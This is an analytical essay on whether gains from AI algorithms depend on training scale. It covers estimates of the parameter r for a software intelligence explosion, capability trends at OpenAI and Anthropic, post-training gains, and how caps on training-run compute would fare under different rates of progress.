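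Each range of compute may have its own set of useful methods, which researchers notice only once they can run experiments at that scale. A method that gives a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain in a much larger run, where even a poor implementation would beat a well-tuned baseline. If so, the gains available at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP need not resemble the ones researchers found at 10^22. Forethought considers this argument only weak evidence against extrapolating from the past. The argument rests partly on an analogy with the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can.

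If compute is frozen at today's budgets, the slower rate still seems the better starting point for a forecast, because it is based on measurements and nobody can count undiscovered methods. But developers have worked at these budgets for only a few years and may have found only a small share of the methods that work at them. A forecast for fixed compute should therefore include a wide range of rates above and below the slower one.

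### Could AI research speed itself up at fixed compute?

If AI systems take over AI research, they might improve the algorithms that produce their successors, which would then do the research even faster. Forecasters use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a runaway version of this process that happens with little or no growth in hardware.

Whether it happens in the standard models depends on a parameter r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above 1, progress keeps accelerating, and below 1 it fizzles out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that analysts commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If those inputs grow 2.7-fold a year, for example, the rates discussed so far give very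 different answers:

| Annual gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.3 |
| 2.83-fold (Ho and colleagues' 2024 model) | 1.05 |
| 1.62-fold (the same, without the effect of growing budgets) | 0.5 |

Existing estimates of r mostly use a rate of about threefold. Epoch AI argues that this rate is too low for recent progress, which makes an explosion look more likely, but that it also includes gains from larger training runs, which makes an explosion look less likely.

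Davidson agrees that scale dependence lowers r but expects the effect to be small, because of how AI companies probably measure their progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the larger compute budget, the company should instead use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold, and r falls by about a quarter.

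The correction is small because the reference algorithm is only a year old. Both years' models are Transformers, so the growth of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM cancels out. This argument works well for gains that companies measure against a year-old algorithm, though Davidson is guessing that they measure gains this way and asks them to publish the data. It does not apply to estimates of r based on Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate, which is an average over a decade that includes the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

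Fixed compute also limits experiments. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that some ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers have to test such ideas in large training runs, however many AI assistants they have. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means research compute. With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress is only about 3.5 times as fast. METR had attributed 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below 50% after allowing for growth in research compute.

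Better training data may be a way around the limit. Data contributed more than recipes in Patel and Han's experiment. Epoch AI suggests that AI researchers might achieve an explosion just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Nobody knows how far this could go. Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI review, leans against an explosion but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year.

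### Capabilities rose faster than training compute

Recent results from leading developers are hard to explain by scale dependence in pretraining, the main training run on text. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The largest models may have used more, since the claim covers most of the models but not all.

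GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If training compute had then grown 4.2-fold a year, a leading model three years later would have used about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP has less than five times GPT-4's compute. With the 0.39 exponent, that increase would raise a scale-dependent gain only about 1.8-fold.

OpenAI also departed from the old trend, in which each GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. The news outlet Transformer calculates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue that trend. Yet Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its combined index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

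Models with similar pretraining loss give more direct evidence. Radar Digital, in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report these scores from capability tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
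| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About the same as o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | | 149 |

If a pretraining method works better at larger scale, it should lower loss. Loss hardly differed between GPT-4o and o3, so such a method cannot explain the 22-point difference in their index scores. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A change in training text could also have helped, because some text improves test scores without lowering loss on the text a developer uses to measure it. The index scores come from tests with different settings, but that is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

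OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning.

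*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other measures of capability did not speed up as much. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, so the drop may partly reflect training on more or better code.

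gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research at once, just as it began to scale up pretraining again. Scale-dependent methods could produce such a jump, because they would have helped less in smaller runs. Separating the effect of the methods from that of the larger runs would require each model's training compute, which developers usually keep secret.

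Forecasters also disagree about whether the faster growth in capabilities will last. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single, roughly twofold speed-up, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. AI coding assistants, which many people credit for Anthropic's speed-up, were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. Both companies may instead have sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. In that case, a forecaster should expect progress to continue at the new pace but has no reason to assume another doubling.

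### What post-training may add

The retraining studies cover pretraining only, so they do not test forecasts about post-training. Pretraining efficiency could improve 1.57-fold a year while overall efficiency improves much faster.

Estimates of post-training gains are rough. Epoch AI lists a typical gain of 5- to 30-fold for a single post-training technique, and about 10-fold for early reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions. These gains come from particular inventions on particular tasks, so they do not give an annual rate. The only annual figure in the list is Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold, which the company does not explain. Developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to estimate a trend.

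Reinforcement learning may depend on scale. Forethought notes that a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, and that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. The evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. Testing for this dependence would be harder than retraining an LSTM, because reinforcement learning comes after several other training stages, each of which affects the result.

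Distillation can produce large savings in training compute. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. The apparent gain of more than thirtyfold depends on leaving out the compute used to train BERT. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, suspects that one of the 2026 Claude models learned partly from a larger one. If so, its own training compute understates the compute needed to create it.

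Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, covers all of this. His main reason is that different approaches all allow for gains of several-fold a year. He doubts this is a coincidence, although he says the approaches mostly share similar weaknesses. Results from computer vision and statements by AI companies also fit. The published estimates do not fully capture post-training, which is a reason to estimate more than threefold a year.

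Ho also finds a 10-fold annual gain suspicious because, compounded over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it implies a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet the two models' algorithms do not look that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent methods explain much of the gap, but is not sure the numbers add up. Because capabilities also rose in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, he favours better data as the explanation for that period.

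Company statements are weaker support than they seem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer, have produced less than a tenfold gain in total since 2018. It suggests that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses may fall from 60% to 40%. If engineers bring it back to 60%, the company could record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though its growth in compute already includes that gain.

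Ho's interval is more useful than the central figure because its ends, 2-fold and 50-fold a year, compound to 32-fold and about 300 million-fold over five years. The rate also comes from a period when developers were expanding their research compute, so a forecaster should not apply it unchanged to a scenario where compute is frozen.

### Caps on the size of training runs

Some policy proposals would limit the compute of any single training run. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would also ban some research on algorithms, because its drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year. The table shows how long a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take to fit under the limit.

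| Annual fall in required compute | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 10 years |
| 3-fold (the draft agreement) | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 2 years |
| 16-fold (Scher's median for catch-up progress) | 1.7 years |

If scale-dependent methods produced most past gains, a cap would remain effective for longer than the drafters assume, and Forethought concludes that banning research would be less necessary. This conclusion is weaker when stronger models already exist, because developers could use distillation, which trains small models on the outputs of large ones, to bring existing capabilities under the cap quickly. Distillation would help them much less to surpass the strongest existing model, so a cap would probably delay new capabilities more effectively than it would contain existing ones.

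The *AI 2040* plan takes the opposite approach and would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects slowing progress to be difficult, because larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to find. Suppose an undiscovered method's advantage over today's methods grows with compute as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. With the 0.39 exponent, a million-fold increase in compute would multiply that advantage by about 200, and researchers would almost certainly notice it.

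Anthropic's disclosure bears on where to set a threshold. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a 10^26 FLOP threshold may miss some capable models. The company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. backslashN worries that agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may already be failing, because developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small to attract attention. Nesov replies that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If a model needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods cut that threefold, training an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP.

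Pachocki proposes that developers adopt a limit on pretraining loss in stages. This limit would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from more compute. It would not restrain the kind of progress that separates o3 from GPT-4o, and Anthropic warns that it would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would instead limit all the compute that a company spends on improving capabilities. Such a limit could cover reinforcement learning and research experiments, which a cap on single training runs can miss, but regulators would have to decide which activities count.
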